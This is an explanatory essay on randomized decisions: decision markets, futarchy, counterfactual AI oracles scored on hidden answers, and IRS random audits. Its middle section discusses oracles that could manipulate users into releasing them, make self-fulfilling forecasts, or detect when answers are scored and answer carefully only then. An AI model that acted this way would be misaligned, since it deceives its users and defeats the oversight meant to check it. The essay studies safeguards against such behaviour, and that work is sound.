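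The middle row shows that a random choice alone isn't enough. Chen and Kash give another example, in which the decision-maker chooses each option with a probability proportional to its forecast and uses a payment formula that would keep a single forecaster honest. If the market's forecasts are already correct, at 80% for one option and 70% for the other, the next forecaster expects to earn the most by changing both to 75%. The decision-maker then can't tell from the forecasts which option is better.

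Chen and colleagues also proved that no payment formula can guarantee honest reports without full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the manager will never hire B, and two forecasters disagree only about B. Their payments can't depend on how B would have done, so the same report is most profitable for both, and it can't be honest for both. Their 2014 article compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question he never marks, but if he might mark any of them and divides the mark by the probability of choosing that question, they have reason to work on them all.

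The guarantee applies to one forecast at a time. Someone who can report twice may mislead the others and then profit from correcting them. The guarantee also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment, so it would not cover a forecaster whose brother is developer B.

### What honest forecasts cost

The manager sometimes has to hire the developer he expects to do worse. If there is a 5% chance that he hires B instead of A, and B is 20 percentage points more likely to finish late, he can expect one more late project in every 100 decisions.

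The honest forecaster's payment also varies widely around its $90 average. There is a 95% chance that the manager hires A and she receives nothing, a 3% chance that he hires B, who finishes on time, and she receives $6,600, and a 2% chance that he hires B, who finishes late, and she owes $5,400. If the manager cut B's chance of being hired to 1%, she could receive $33,000 or owe $27,000. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters are indifferent to such risks, but many people would refuse to take part.

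The manager's budget therefore limits how rarely he can choose B. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest affordable probability by dividing the largest unscaled payment he might owe for an option by the most he can spend. If the market opened with B at 30% and closed at 60%, that payment is $330. With $6,600 to spend, he has to give B at least a 5% chance, and with $33,000, at least 1%. No finite budget is enough if the probability can fall to zero.

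The forecasters also have to believe that the manager will follow the random draw. If it picks B, he has a strong reason to draw again, and if they expect him to, B's real probability is zero and they can again profit by lying. In 2011, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a manager who hires the slower developer on purpose isn't credible, and thought that practical use would probably have to wait for a more credible design. Their 2014 article relaxes the requirement slightly by letting the manager keep his probabilities private in advance, as long as forecasters trust that every option has some chance of being chosen and that he will scale the payments to match. Having an outsider conduct the draw in public would presumably help.

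In the hiring example, the company that wants the forecasts is also the one harmed when a random choice turns out badly. If a hospital used a decision market to choose treatments, the harm would fall on patients instead. Once well-informed forecasters agreed that treatment B was worse, clinical equipoise would be gone, and the hospital would be giving some patients the worse treatment largely to keep its forecasters honest. That would be very hard to defend if the treatments differed much.

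### Recommendations, shares and proxies

A manager who consults only one forecaster can avoid the draw. Chen and Kash analyse a payment formula, from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, that is equivalent to the formula above minus a further $1,000 if the project is late. An honest forecaster then expects to be paid $1,000 times the square of the chosen developer's chance, which is $640 if the manager hires A and $360 if he hires B. She does best by getting A hired and stating A's chance accurately. But her payment is the same whatever chance she states for B, provided it is lower than A's, so the manager learns whom to hire but has no reason to trust the forecast for the developer he rejects.

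Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the client pays the adviser a share of the profit and asks only for a recommendation. Neither version extends easily to a group. If each forecaster is paid only for improving on the previous forecast, the last one is again tempted to steer the decision towards the option she knows most about. Paying each forecaster a full score removes the temptation, but the client then pays repeatedly for the same information. Chen and Kash suggest making such an offer only occasionally, perhaps to one random trader a day.

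*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) keeps the random draw but lets people trade shares, as in most betting markets. With a 5% chance of hiring B, a share in "B finishes on time" pays $20 if the manager hires B and B is on time, and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes B has a 60% chance of finishing on time values the share at 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = 60 cents, so the price can still be read as a probability. Traders pay in advance and can't end up owing more, which removes the risk of a $5,400 bill. In exchange, they give up the refund when the manager hires someone else. At these odds, a buyer has a 97% chance of losing the whole 60 cents. She also won't know exactly what a winning share pays until trading closes, because the payout depends on B's chance of being hired, which the final prices determine.

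*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes how the manager can always choose the option that looks best, by paying forecasters to predict something he can observe whatever he decides. For example, he might give one of the developers a short test and keep the result secret. The forecasters predict the result for each developer, and he scores their predictions for the one he tested. If he has no such evidence, he can pay one adviser a share of the profit to reveal what she knows, or reward two advisers when their evidence agrees and penalize them for agreeing whatever their evidence shows.

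The test is only a rough guide to the project. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, an option that would succeed produces a good signal two-thirds of the time, and one that would fail produces a good signal one-third of the time. A forecaster who gives A an 80% chance of finishing on time and B a 60% chance would therefore give A a 60% chance of a good test result and B about 53%. Differences between forecasts shrink to a third, and rewards depend on the square of the difference, so her correction to B is worth $10 instead of $90.

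The larger drawback is that nobody tests what the rejected option would have done. The method assumes that the manager's evidence and the forecasters' evidence are related only because both depend on the truth, and that the manager reports his honestly. If a misleading CV has impressed everyone, including whoever marked the test, forecasters will earn money by predicting the shared mistake. The method also requires that the adviser who supplies the evidence not collude with the people predicting it.

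The forecasters and the decision-maker in these simulations were all learning programs. Each forecaster had twelve adjustable numbers and improved by trial and error as it received its payments. After training, the programs together performed about as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's evidence. So these payments can train software as well as motivate people, at least when the evidence is independent, as it was by design here. It may not be independent when the forecasters are language models trained on much the same text.

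### Do the prices measure cause or correlation?

Hanson's best-known use for decision markets is futarchy, in which traders would bet on national welfare under each proposed policy and the government would adopt the policy with the better price. Critics object that these prices may reflect only correlation, not a policy's effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-Un stays in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of being elected president and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. The prices of bets on an attack that stand only if she wins would then reflect a correlation that she did not cause.

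The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example about Tesla in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Elon Musk, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage the company. Traders could therefore expect a lower share price if he goes than if he stays, even though they think replacing him would help.

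Letting the prices make the decision removes the chair's motives, but Dynomight argues that a bias remains. In one example, traders bet on two coins, and the market's operator will toss the one with the higher price. A share in that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and all bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. If traders expect to learn which it is before the market closes, they will pay almost $1 for B, because if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

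According to Dynomight, no payout formula can fix this as long as traders get a refund whenever the price ends up too low. Two people who disagree only about what would happen in the refunded cases will make the same bids. This is essentially the reasoning behind Chen and colleagues' theorem, applied to policies that the market rejects.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that the coin prices are biased but considers the problem avoidable. He argues that it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before the decision is made. He would therefore let people with inside knowledge trade, and would announce the time of each decision just before it. When someone ran the coin market as a real experiment, they revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Bidders pushed B's price far above A's before the reveal, but the closing prices were right.

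The closing prices can also be wrong if nobody knows when the market will close. In another of Dynomight's examples, the market is as likely to close before coin B's nature is revealed as after. The bet on B is worth 59 cents if the market closes early, but if it closes late, the bet stands only when B is the heads coin, so a fair price is about 74 cents. At that price, an early close means coin B is tossed even though it is slightly worse than coin A. Little is lost here, but the same calculation gives a price of about 62 cents to a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, which would still beat coin A's 60 cents. To fix this, Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

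That should work when information arrives from outside and everyone can trade on it. It is less convincing for the Tesla example, since the relevant information is in the chair's head and the law would usually stop her from betting on her own company's shares. In the market with the uncertain closing time, traders overpay even for the coin that is ahead, because they may still get a refund. This contradicts one reader's reply to Dynomight, which argued that the bias affects only options that are unlikely to win, because nobody would overpay for a bet that is about to take effect.

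Hanson and Dynomight agree that deciding at random would remove the bias, and a few random decisions are enough. A government or company could announce that it will settle one question in 1,000 by tossing a coin. It could let the bets stand only on that question, refund the bets on the other 999, and decide those by following the prices. Nobody can influence a coin toss by distorting a forecast, or learn anything about anyone's motives from the result, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to keep forecasters honest, without dividing the score by anything. If every question resembled the choice between developers A and B, the coin would pick the worse option once in 2,000 decisions, causing one additional late project in 10,000.

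But the forecaster's $90 would shrink to less than 5 cents, because her correction to B counts only one time in 2,000. To restore the $90, the organization would have to pay her $660,000 when the coin comes up B and B finishes on time. With 1,000 questions open at once, it could at least let traders stake the same money on all of them, since only one set of bets will stand.

For a single major decision, the organization would still have to be willing to follow the result of a coin toss. The market price would also reflect what traders expect to happen after a coin toss, and investors may react quite differently to a chief executive dismissed at random than to one whose board chose to dismiss him.

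## An AI whose answer is sometimes never read

In a decision market, a forecaster may profit from a false report because the report changes which option the manager chooses. A forecaster with enough readers can also bring about the event she predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an AI that is rewarded for predicting share prices correctly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that could match people at general problem-solving.) If the AI predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt. The AI then receives its full reward because its prediction was accurate.

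The AI doesn't need to intend any of this. If self-fulfilling answers score well, training that rewards accuracy will favour them.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a way to remove that reward. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI confined to answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would manipulate the oracle's users into releasing it. Their "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing from any effect its answers have on readers.

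### Why the best answer ignores its readers

A user asks for a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers with a number o. Usually the computer then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people see the answer. With some small probability there is an erasure event, E. The computer hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real profit and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

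I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)².

The cases that people read contribute nothing, so the expected reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E], the chance of erasure times the average score when it happens. The random draw ignores the answer, so P(E) is the same whatever the oracle says and has no bearing on which answer is best. (The manager in a decision market had to divide each score by a probability because forecasters could influence it. Here they can't.)

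When an erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o can't affect F. Let m be the expected value of F in that case. The average squared error is then

E[(F − o)² | E] = variance of F given E + (m − o)²

The oracle can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if o = m. Its best answer is therefore m, the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose a company will earn either 4 or 8, with equal probability, if the forecast stays hidden. The oracle loses 4 points on average if it answers 6 and 20 if it answers 10, even if publishing a forecast of 10 would have made it come true. The oracle has no incentive to influence readers, because its answer affects its score only when nobody reads it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Part I (2019), reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram.

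### The 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the prediction is public, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the network predicts 6.

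The network learned only from the erased cases. Its error fell to zero on those but stayed well above zero on published predictions. The simulation's rules imply that a fully trained oracle underestimates each published profit by 30% of its unpublished value, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

That second error is intended. The oracle could eliminate it by predicting 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A developer who kept retraining the oracle on published results would move its forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5. Its forecasts would then be perfect, but partly because they had changed the profits. In this example the forecasts raise profits, but the same training could also settle on a forecast of bankruptcy.

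The simulation is a weak test of the idea. The network only had to learn 26 fixed numbers, and it couldn't plan or persuade anyone. Its success follows almost directly from the formula and provides little evidence about how a more capable AI would behave.

The gap between 6 and 7.8 measures the effect of publication. Because answers are hidden at random, a user who records the outcomes in both groups can estimate how much the oracle's answers change events. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) covers how to detect such effects, and treats an outcome as depending on both the case and the prediction made about it. If hidden and published forecasts lead to the same results, users can rely on the oracle's answers without adjusting for the effect of publishing them.

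### What must happen after an erasure

The computer must be able to score the answer without human help. If a person reads a hidden answer to judge it, the oracle could earn a high score by influencing her. The question therefore needs a precise definition, a trusted source for the result and a date by which the result will be known. Armstrong later ran a competition for good questions to ask an oracle, and the rules of the *Contest* required entrants to specify the length of each episode and how to calculate the outcome.

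When a question is about a decision, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example "will this medical treatment work", the answer is informative only if doctors actually try the treatment when an erasure occurs. Letting doctors pick the patients would bring back selective labels, so a hospital that wants trustworthy forecasts for two treatments would have to both hide the answer and choose the treatment at random. With a 1% chance of erasure and an even split between the treatments, each treatment would provide a scored answer once in 200 questions on average.

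The user must also not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle predicts what happens when its own answer is hidden, so its prediction would then include the effect of the second oracle's answer. Two oracles could end up making predictions that depend on each other's influence. The same thing can happen by accident if two firms run oracles on the same market. If each firm independently hides 1% of its answers, then 99% of the time that one firm's answer is hidden, the other's is public. The firms could avoid this by sharing one random draw.

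The same article proposes another design for cases where hiding answers is impractical. The user reads every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of safe ones. For example, to find out which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for both the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. The random project provides the comparison that is usually missing, though a single comparison would be a very noisy measure of the oracle's judgement.

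### The price of a hidden answer

The only answers that can be scored are the ones hidden from the user. If each answer is worth $1,000 to her and 1% are hidden, she loses $10 per question on average. Learning is also slow, because at that rate it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, or about 274 years at one question a day. Hiding 10% would shorten this to 27 years.

Asking many questions at once helps, because the reward can be the sum of their scores. But 26 forecasts for the same quarter all depend on the same economy, so the oracle learns less from them than from 26 forecasts spread over different years.

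Developers can save time by starting with old data, since an oracle can't have influenced anything that happened before it existed. Dai (2019) equates the method with a form of supervised learning in the title of a post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers. Random erasures keep adding new examples of the kind people are asking about now, which matters because patterns in old data may no longer hold.

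Sometimes the hidden answer will be important, like a flood warning. Even then, nobody is allowed to open it, because an exception for emergencies would let answers affect outcomes in the scored cases. The people in the flood's path would suffer as a result, and once the oracle had a good record, hiding its warnings would be as hard to defend as withholding ECMO from newborns after evidence had shown that the treatment worked. The design suits questions where a missing answer does little harm, such as routine sales forecasts.

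### Imagined erasures and occasional human verdicts

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that works without hiding any real answers. The oracle has a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in that world, then displays this answer in the real one.

The oracle has to learn what happens after a blank screen, but its users never see one. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures solve this problem and can be seen as a special kind of exploration. He suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them nothing about the present one. This requires erasing fewer answers, but it has the same problem as using past records. If investors ask about a company mainly when they are worried about it, the periods when nobody asked will be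 unusually calm, and the oracle's forecasts will be too optimistic.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals, also suggests asking questions as if the answer would be deleted. It warns that any probability may appear valid if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data. A second copy of the AI could check whether revealing the first one's answer would cause harm, but this wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

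Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied a related idea to machines that make too many decisions for people to supervise. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a hypothetical system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, a person reviews the decision, taking as long as necessary, even if the verdict comes long after the machine has acted. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction in deciding what to do.

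This scheme randomly selects which decisions get a real verdict, without hiding the AI's answer. Because any decision could be reviewed, the AI has something definite to predict. Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of review above zero: reviewers who are never called on forget how to do the job, and all but the most sophisticated systems need some real verdicts to learn from. One reviewer could cover thousands of machines. If 1,000 machines each make 1,000 decisions a day, about ten of those million decisions are selected for review.

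Those ten would be a poor safeguard against rare mistakes. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, the machines make ten of them a day, but the coin selects one only about once every 27 years. The scheme therefore relies on the AI to infer from ordinary reviews what a person would say about unusual cases. A verdict is also only an opinion about the decision and gives no evidence of what would have happened under the alternative.

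### Could the AI tell which answers count?

The oracle's reward is zero whenever people read its answer, whatever it says. If it could detect that people were about to read an answer, it would have no incentive to manipulate them, but none to be accurate either. It would then give careful answers only when nobody was going to read them.

The simplest remedy is to make the draw after the oracle has answered, using a source of randomness it can't predict, so that there is no result to detect while it is answering. This matters more now that AI systems have shown some ability to detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

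People could undo this by making exceptions. If a hospital never hides answers to urgent questions, the oracle can tell from a question's urgency that its answer won't be scored, and it gets no feedback on such questions. Full support is as necessary here as it is for decisions, so every answer needs some chance of being hidden. Exceptions based on the answer would be worse. With the squared-error score above, the oracle can only lose points when an answer is erased, so it would gain by making every answer sound too urgent to hide.

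A harder problem is that training may produce an AI that tries to keep its errors low over many questions, not just the present one. Such an AI gets no reward for a published answer, but it can use that answer to make a later question easier. For example, a forecast that bankrupts a company makes the company's next quarterly profit easy to predict. Hiding the later answer doesn't help, because the damage comes from the earlier one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee holds only if each question is a separate episode and the oracle is indifferent to later ones.

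Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this through training. Their version of the Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not use the consequences of its published predictions to reward it, or even to choose between versions of it. They may still record those consequences as data for a later training run. Users don't have to give up answers for the AI to be scored, although a separate safety check withholds any answer that seems too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't happen to favour them. They give reasons to expect both conditions to hold, but report no experiment.

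### Is a forecast for an unadvised world any use?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer is based on the assumption that nobody would read it, which anyone reading it knows is false.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will see the answer too, and both their money and her effort depend on it. A counterfactual oracle would answer 40%, the chance of success without any forecast. But in Heitzig's model, publishing "40%" discourages people and reduces the chance to about 31%. Publishing "31%" instead reduces it to 23%, and repeating this correction moves the forecast towards 10%, which would be accurate if published. Forecasts of 80% and 90% would also be accurate if published. An oracle that had to give a self-fulfilling answer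 could therefore choose whether she would probably fail or probably succeed.

Heitzig wants to remove that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. One rule gives values between 10% and 40% in this example, which leaves out the possibility that confidence would save the company. Another rule, which has to include every self-fulfilling answer, gives the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much help. The oracle also has to know how people would react to each possible answer, although it can only observe their reaction to the one it gives. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

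His objection is strongest when everyone reacts to the forecast at once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, mentions a route that becomes congested because so many drivers heard it was the fastest. Telling drivers which road would have been fastest without the announcement doesn't help them.

For warnings, though, it is often right to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens, so no published probability can be correct. If the government does nothing when it has no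 forecast, a counterfactual oracle would predict a large outbreak. Publishing that prediction would make it false, because the government would impose distancing and prevent the outbreak, as a public health warning is meant to do.

Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome of each action instead, which here means forecasting an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Both forecasts stay true whoever reads them, as long as they affect infections only through the decision about distancing. But the government can check only the forecast for the action it takes, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts even when they are made this way. The government would have the same problem as the manager in a decision market, and Chen and colleagues' solution would require it to choose distancing at random some of the time.

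### No known test with language models

There is no known test of erasure in a deployed AI system, and no known experiment on whether language models learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The simulation with 26 companies is the only trial of erasure found. The work from 2025 and 2026 described here is mostly theoretical, and none of it measures how a language model behaves when its forecasts affect events.

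Whether today's models pose this danger depends on how developers train them. A model trained to forecast questions that were settled before its training can't have influenced the answers. A model has an incentive to influence outcomes when a company publishes its forecasts and then rewards it for their accuracy, which would be a natural way to improve a popular forecasting service.

Such a service could run the missing test by hiding a random 5% of its forecasts and recording what happens in every case. Suppose that, among companies forecast to miss a debt payment, publishing the forecast raises the share that miss one from 50% to 55%. The service would need about 16,500 forecasts, some 825 of them hidden, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the sample-size method used for the Kenyan trial, adjusted for unequal groups. If it hid half of its forecasts, it would need about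 3,100 in total. Either test would show whether publication harms companies. To find out whether training makes the model exploit this effect, the service would also have to train one copy on the outcomes of published forecasts and another on the outcomes of hidden ones, then compare the two copies' forecasts for the same companies.

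## How many decisions to randomize: tax audits and the arithmetic of the budget

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because a model flags them and others at random. Random audits usually bring in less money, but without them the IRS would learn only about the kinds of cheating it already looks for. Its data have selective labels, because it never finds out what an audit would have revealed about a return it didn't audit. The IRS has a limited number of auditors, so it has to decide how many to assign to random audits.

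*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), written by university researchers and IRS staff, describes the two kinds of audit. Operational audits are meant to recover unpaid tax and usually cover only a few issues. For research audits, the IRS groups returns by income and the tax credits claimed, draws some at random from each group, and checks them almost line by line. It uses the results to fit the formula that picks many of the operational audits and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (Johnson) gives the latest projection as $696 billion for 2022.

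A research audit takes an honest taxpayer's time and perhaps requires paying an accountant. In a simulation by Henderson and colleagues, 53% of randomly chosen audits found less than $200 of unpaid tax, compared with 37% of audits chosen purely for expected revenue. They also cite research suggesting that such fruitless audits can make people less compliant afterwards. *Tax Administration* (2003), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes IRS efforts to minimize the burden on the roughly 47,000 taxpayers in the first sample.

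According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, proposed in 2021 and 2022 that Congress compensate people whose research audits result in no change to their tax. If half of 4,000 research audits resulted in no change and the government paid $1,000 for each, compensation would cost only $2 million a year. It would shift some of the cost of the evidence from the people audited to the public, which benefits from it.

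Random selection doesn't reveal cheating that auditors miss. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS adds an estimate of this undetected cheating, which raises its figure for under-reported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Auditing more returns in the same way would not make that adjustment more reliable.

### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could use the same audits to recover unpaid tax and estimate the tax gap. In their method, adaptive bin sampling, a model first predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. The method converts these predictions into scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return from that bin uniformly at random. The IRS can also choose a few of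 the returns with the highest predictions without randomizing.

Suppose the IRS can audit 600 of 10,000 returns, and the bins' average scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Bin | Returns | Chance of picking the bin | Expected audits | Chance that a given return is audited | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low predictions | 6,000 | 10% | 60 | 1% | 100 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 30% | 180 | 6% | 16.7 |
| High predictions | 1,000 | 60% | 360 | 36% | 2.8 |

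Most audits go to returns that look promising, but every return has some chance of being audited, so the IRS can estimate the total by inverse propensity weighting, which divides the amount each audit finds by the chance that the return was audited. A return in the low bin has a 1% chance, so $1,000 found there counts as $100,000.

The IRS can adjust how steeply the scores rise with the predictions. Steeper scores send more audits to the high bin, which brings in more money but makes the estimate noisier. Setting a minimum probability for each bin limits the noise. Stripe made a similar compromise with its falling curve for reversing blocked payments.

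Henderson and colleagues tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Each year, the simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. It received the results a year later and estimated the average underpayment. The researchers ran each method on 20 random subsets of the data.

| How the agency chose audits | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
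|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bin sampling, set for accuracy | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

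Audits chosen by bin sampling found about 5% to 7% less tax than auditing only the returns with the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. Bin sampling's estimates were almost exactly right on average, whereas always following the predictions produced an estimate 16% off.

However, an estimate that is right on average can still be far off. With both kinds of error combined, the bin-sampling estimates were typically off by 25% to 31%, the estimates based only on the highest predictions by about 19%, and the mixed method with a model-based estimate by about 10%. An agency that just wanted the closest figure would choose the mixed method, even though its estimate is biased.

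Henderson and colleagues consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. One reason to agree is that random errors tend to cancel when the agency averages several years of estimates, while a bias may persist. The bias could also change when people find a new way to cheat, and the agency could not easily notice. But the IRS would need several years of bin sampling to benefit from averaging, and a minister or legislator who wants one year's figure may reasonably prefer the closer estimate, even if it is biased.

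The simulation was also easier than real auditing. The agency could audit about 6% of returns, a much larger share than the real IRS can, and taxpayers did not change their behaviour in response. Henderson and colleagues warn that following the predictions might leave much more unexplored in a larger population.

The choice of method also affects who gets audited. Methods that found more tax tended to select people with higher incomes. One method, which deliberately favoured returns for which the model's predictions were uncertain, selected high earners even more often but didn't find more tax. Exploration here often meant auditing high earners, whereas Bird and colleagues worried that it would burden minorities.

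### Fewer random audits since 2016

The IRS has since changed its research audits in a similar direction, although the published accounts don't say that it uses bin sampling. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS conducted 12,500 to 14,200 research audits a year from 2007 to 2015, then cut them to 3,400 for 2016 and 4,000 for 2017 because it had fewer resources. For tax year 2019, it selected 4,000 returns in the traditional way and another 4,000 with AI models.

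The AI models sort returns into groups by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or haven't been seen recently. The IRS draws 1,500 returns at random from these groups, so every return has some chance of being selected. It then picks another 2,500 that seem likely to produce a large change in tax. Only the first sample is designed to represent taxpayers in general. If the new groups were no better or worse than the old ones, cutting the sample from 14,200 to 1,500 would roughly triple the margin of error.

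The IRS dropped the traditional method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. By October 2024 it had written part of an evaluation plan, but in May 2025 officials told GAO that work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

The IRS also knows little about the AI models that select operational audits. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), concludes that the IRS has no process for showing whether those models do better than earlier methods. The random research audits can't easily settle this. If a model would flag the riskiest 1% of returns, a simple random sample of 1,500 returns would include only about 15 of them. To compare two models, the IRS could instead randomly assign half of the available audit slots to each.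 This would add little burden for taxpayers, since the IRS was going to carry out those audits anyway.

Staff cuts have made this harder. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell by 35% to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. In January 2026, auditing and collections had 17,517 workers, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave them with too little data to retrain their models reliably.

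The projection of $696 billion relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reported on 20 September 2026 that the IRS had still not published an update due in autumn 2025. Johnson fears the delay will make it harder to tell how the staff cuts and new tax laws have affected compliance. An agency with too few auditors has an obvious reason to cut the audits that bring in the least money, but it then loses the evidence it needs to show what the cuts have cost.

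### Small shares need many more cases

Suppose a hospital withholds an AI's advice in a random share q of N cases and compares the rate of bad outcomes with and without it. If outcomes vary about equally in both groups, with variance σ², the variance of the estimated difference is

σ²/(qN) + σ²/[(1 − q)N] = σ²/[Nq(1 − q)]

To keep the precision fixed, N has to be proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)]. The number of cases without advice, qN, is then proportional to 1/(1 − q).

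When q falls from 50% to 5%, the first expression rises from 4 to about 21, so the hospital needs about 5.3 times as many cases. The second falls from 2 to 1.05, so the hospital withholds advice from about half as many patients. The forecasting service that could hide either half or 5% of its forecasts faced the same choice.

Making the share of cases with withheld advice very small achieves little. For the same precision, going from 10% to 1% requires nine times as many cases but reduces the number withheld by only 9%. However small the share, the hospital has to withhold advice from at least half as many patients as in an even split, because the comparison can't be more precise than the estimate for the smaller group. Small shares therefore suit a payments company with millions of cases better than a clinic with a few thousand patients.

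### Regret and error

A hospital could try to reduce the harm by changing the shares as results come in, like the urn in the Michigan ECMO trial. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines. They measure the cost as regret, the total outcome lost by not taking the best decision every time. Simchi-Levi and Wang, in *Multi-armed bandit experimental design*, proved that no such scheme can keep both regret and estimation error low in every situation. Leaving out technical details, their bound is

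error × √regret ≥ a constant

where the error is in the estimated difference between the two options, and the bound applies to the worst case for whichever scheme the hospital chooses.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. If the worse option loses g each time and the hospital uses it n times, the regret is gn. The error in estimating that option's average outcome is about σ/√n. Multiplying the error by √(gn) gives σ√g, which doesn't depend on n. To halve the error, the hospital has to use the worse option four times as often, which also quadruples its regret.

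Better statistical methods can't avoid this. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025), which extends the bound to cases where treating one person affects others, explains why. If two situations differ only slightly in how good the neglected option is, a scheme that rarely tries that option will collect almost the same data in both, so any estimate based on those data must be wrong in at least one of them.

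Some standard bandit algorithms keep regret low by using the worse option only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of cases. Going from 1,000 cases to a million then only doubles the number of times they use it, which reduces the error in estimating its performance by about 30%. Such an algorithm may soon make good decisions, but it remains a poor way to find out how much better the favoured option is.

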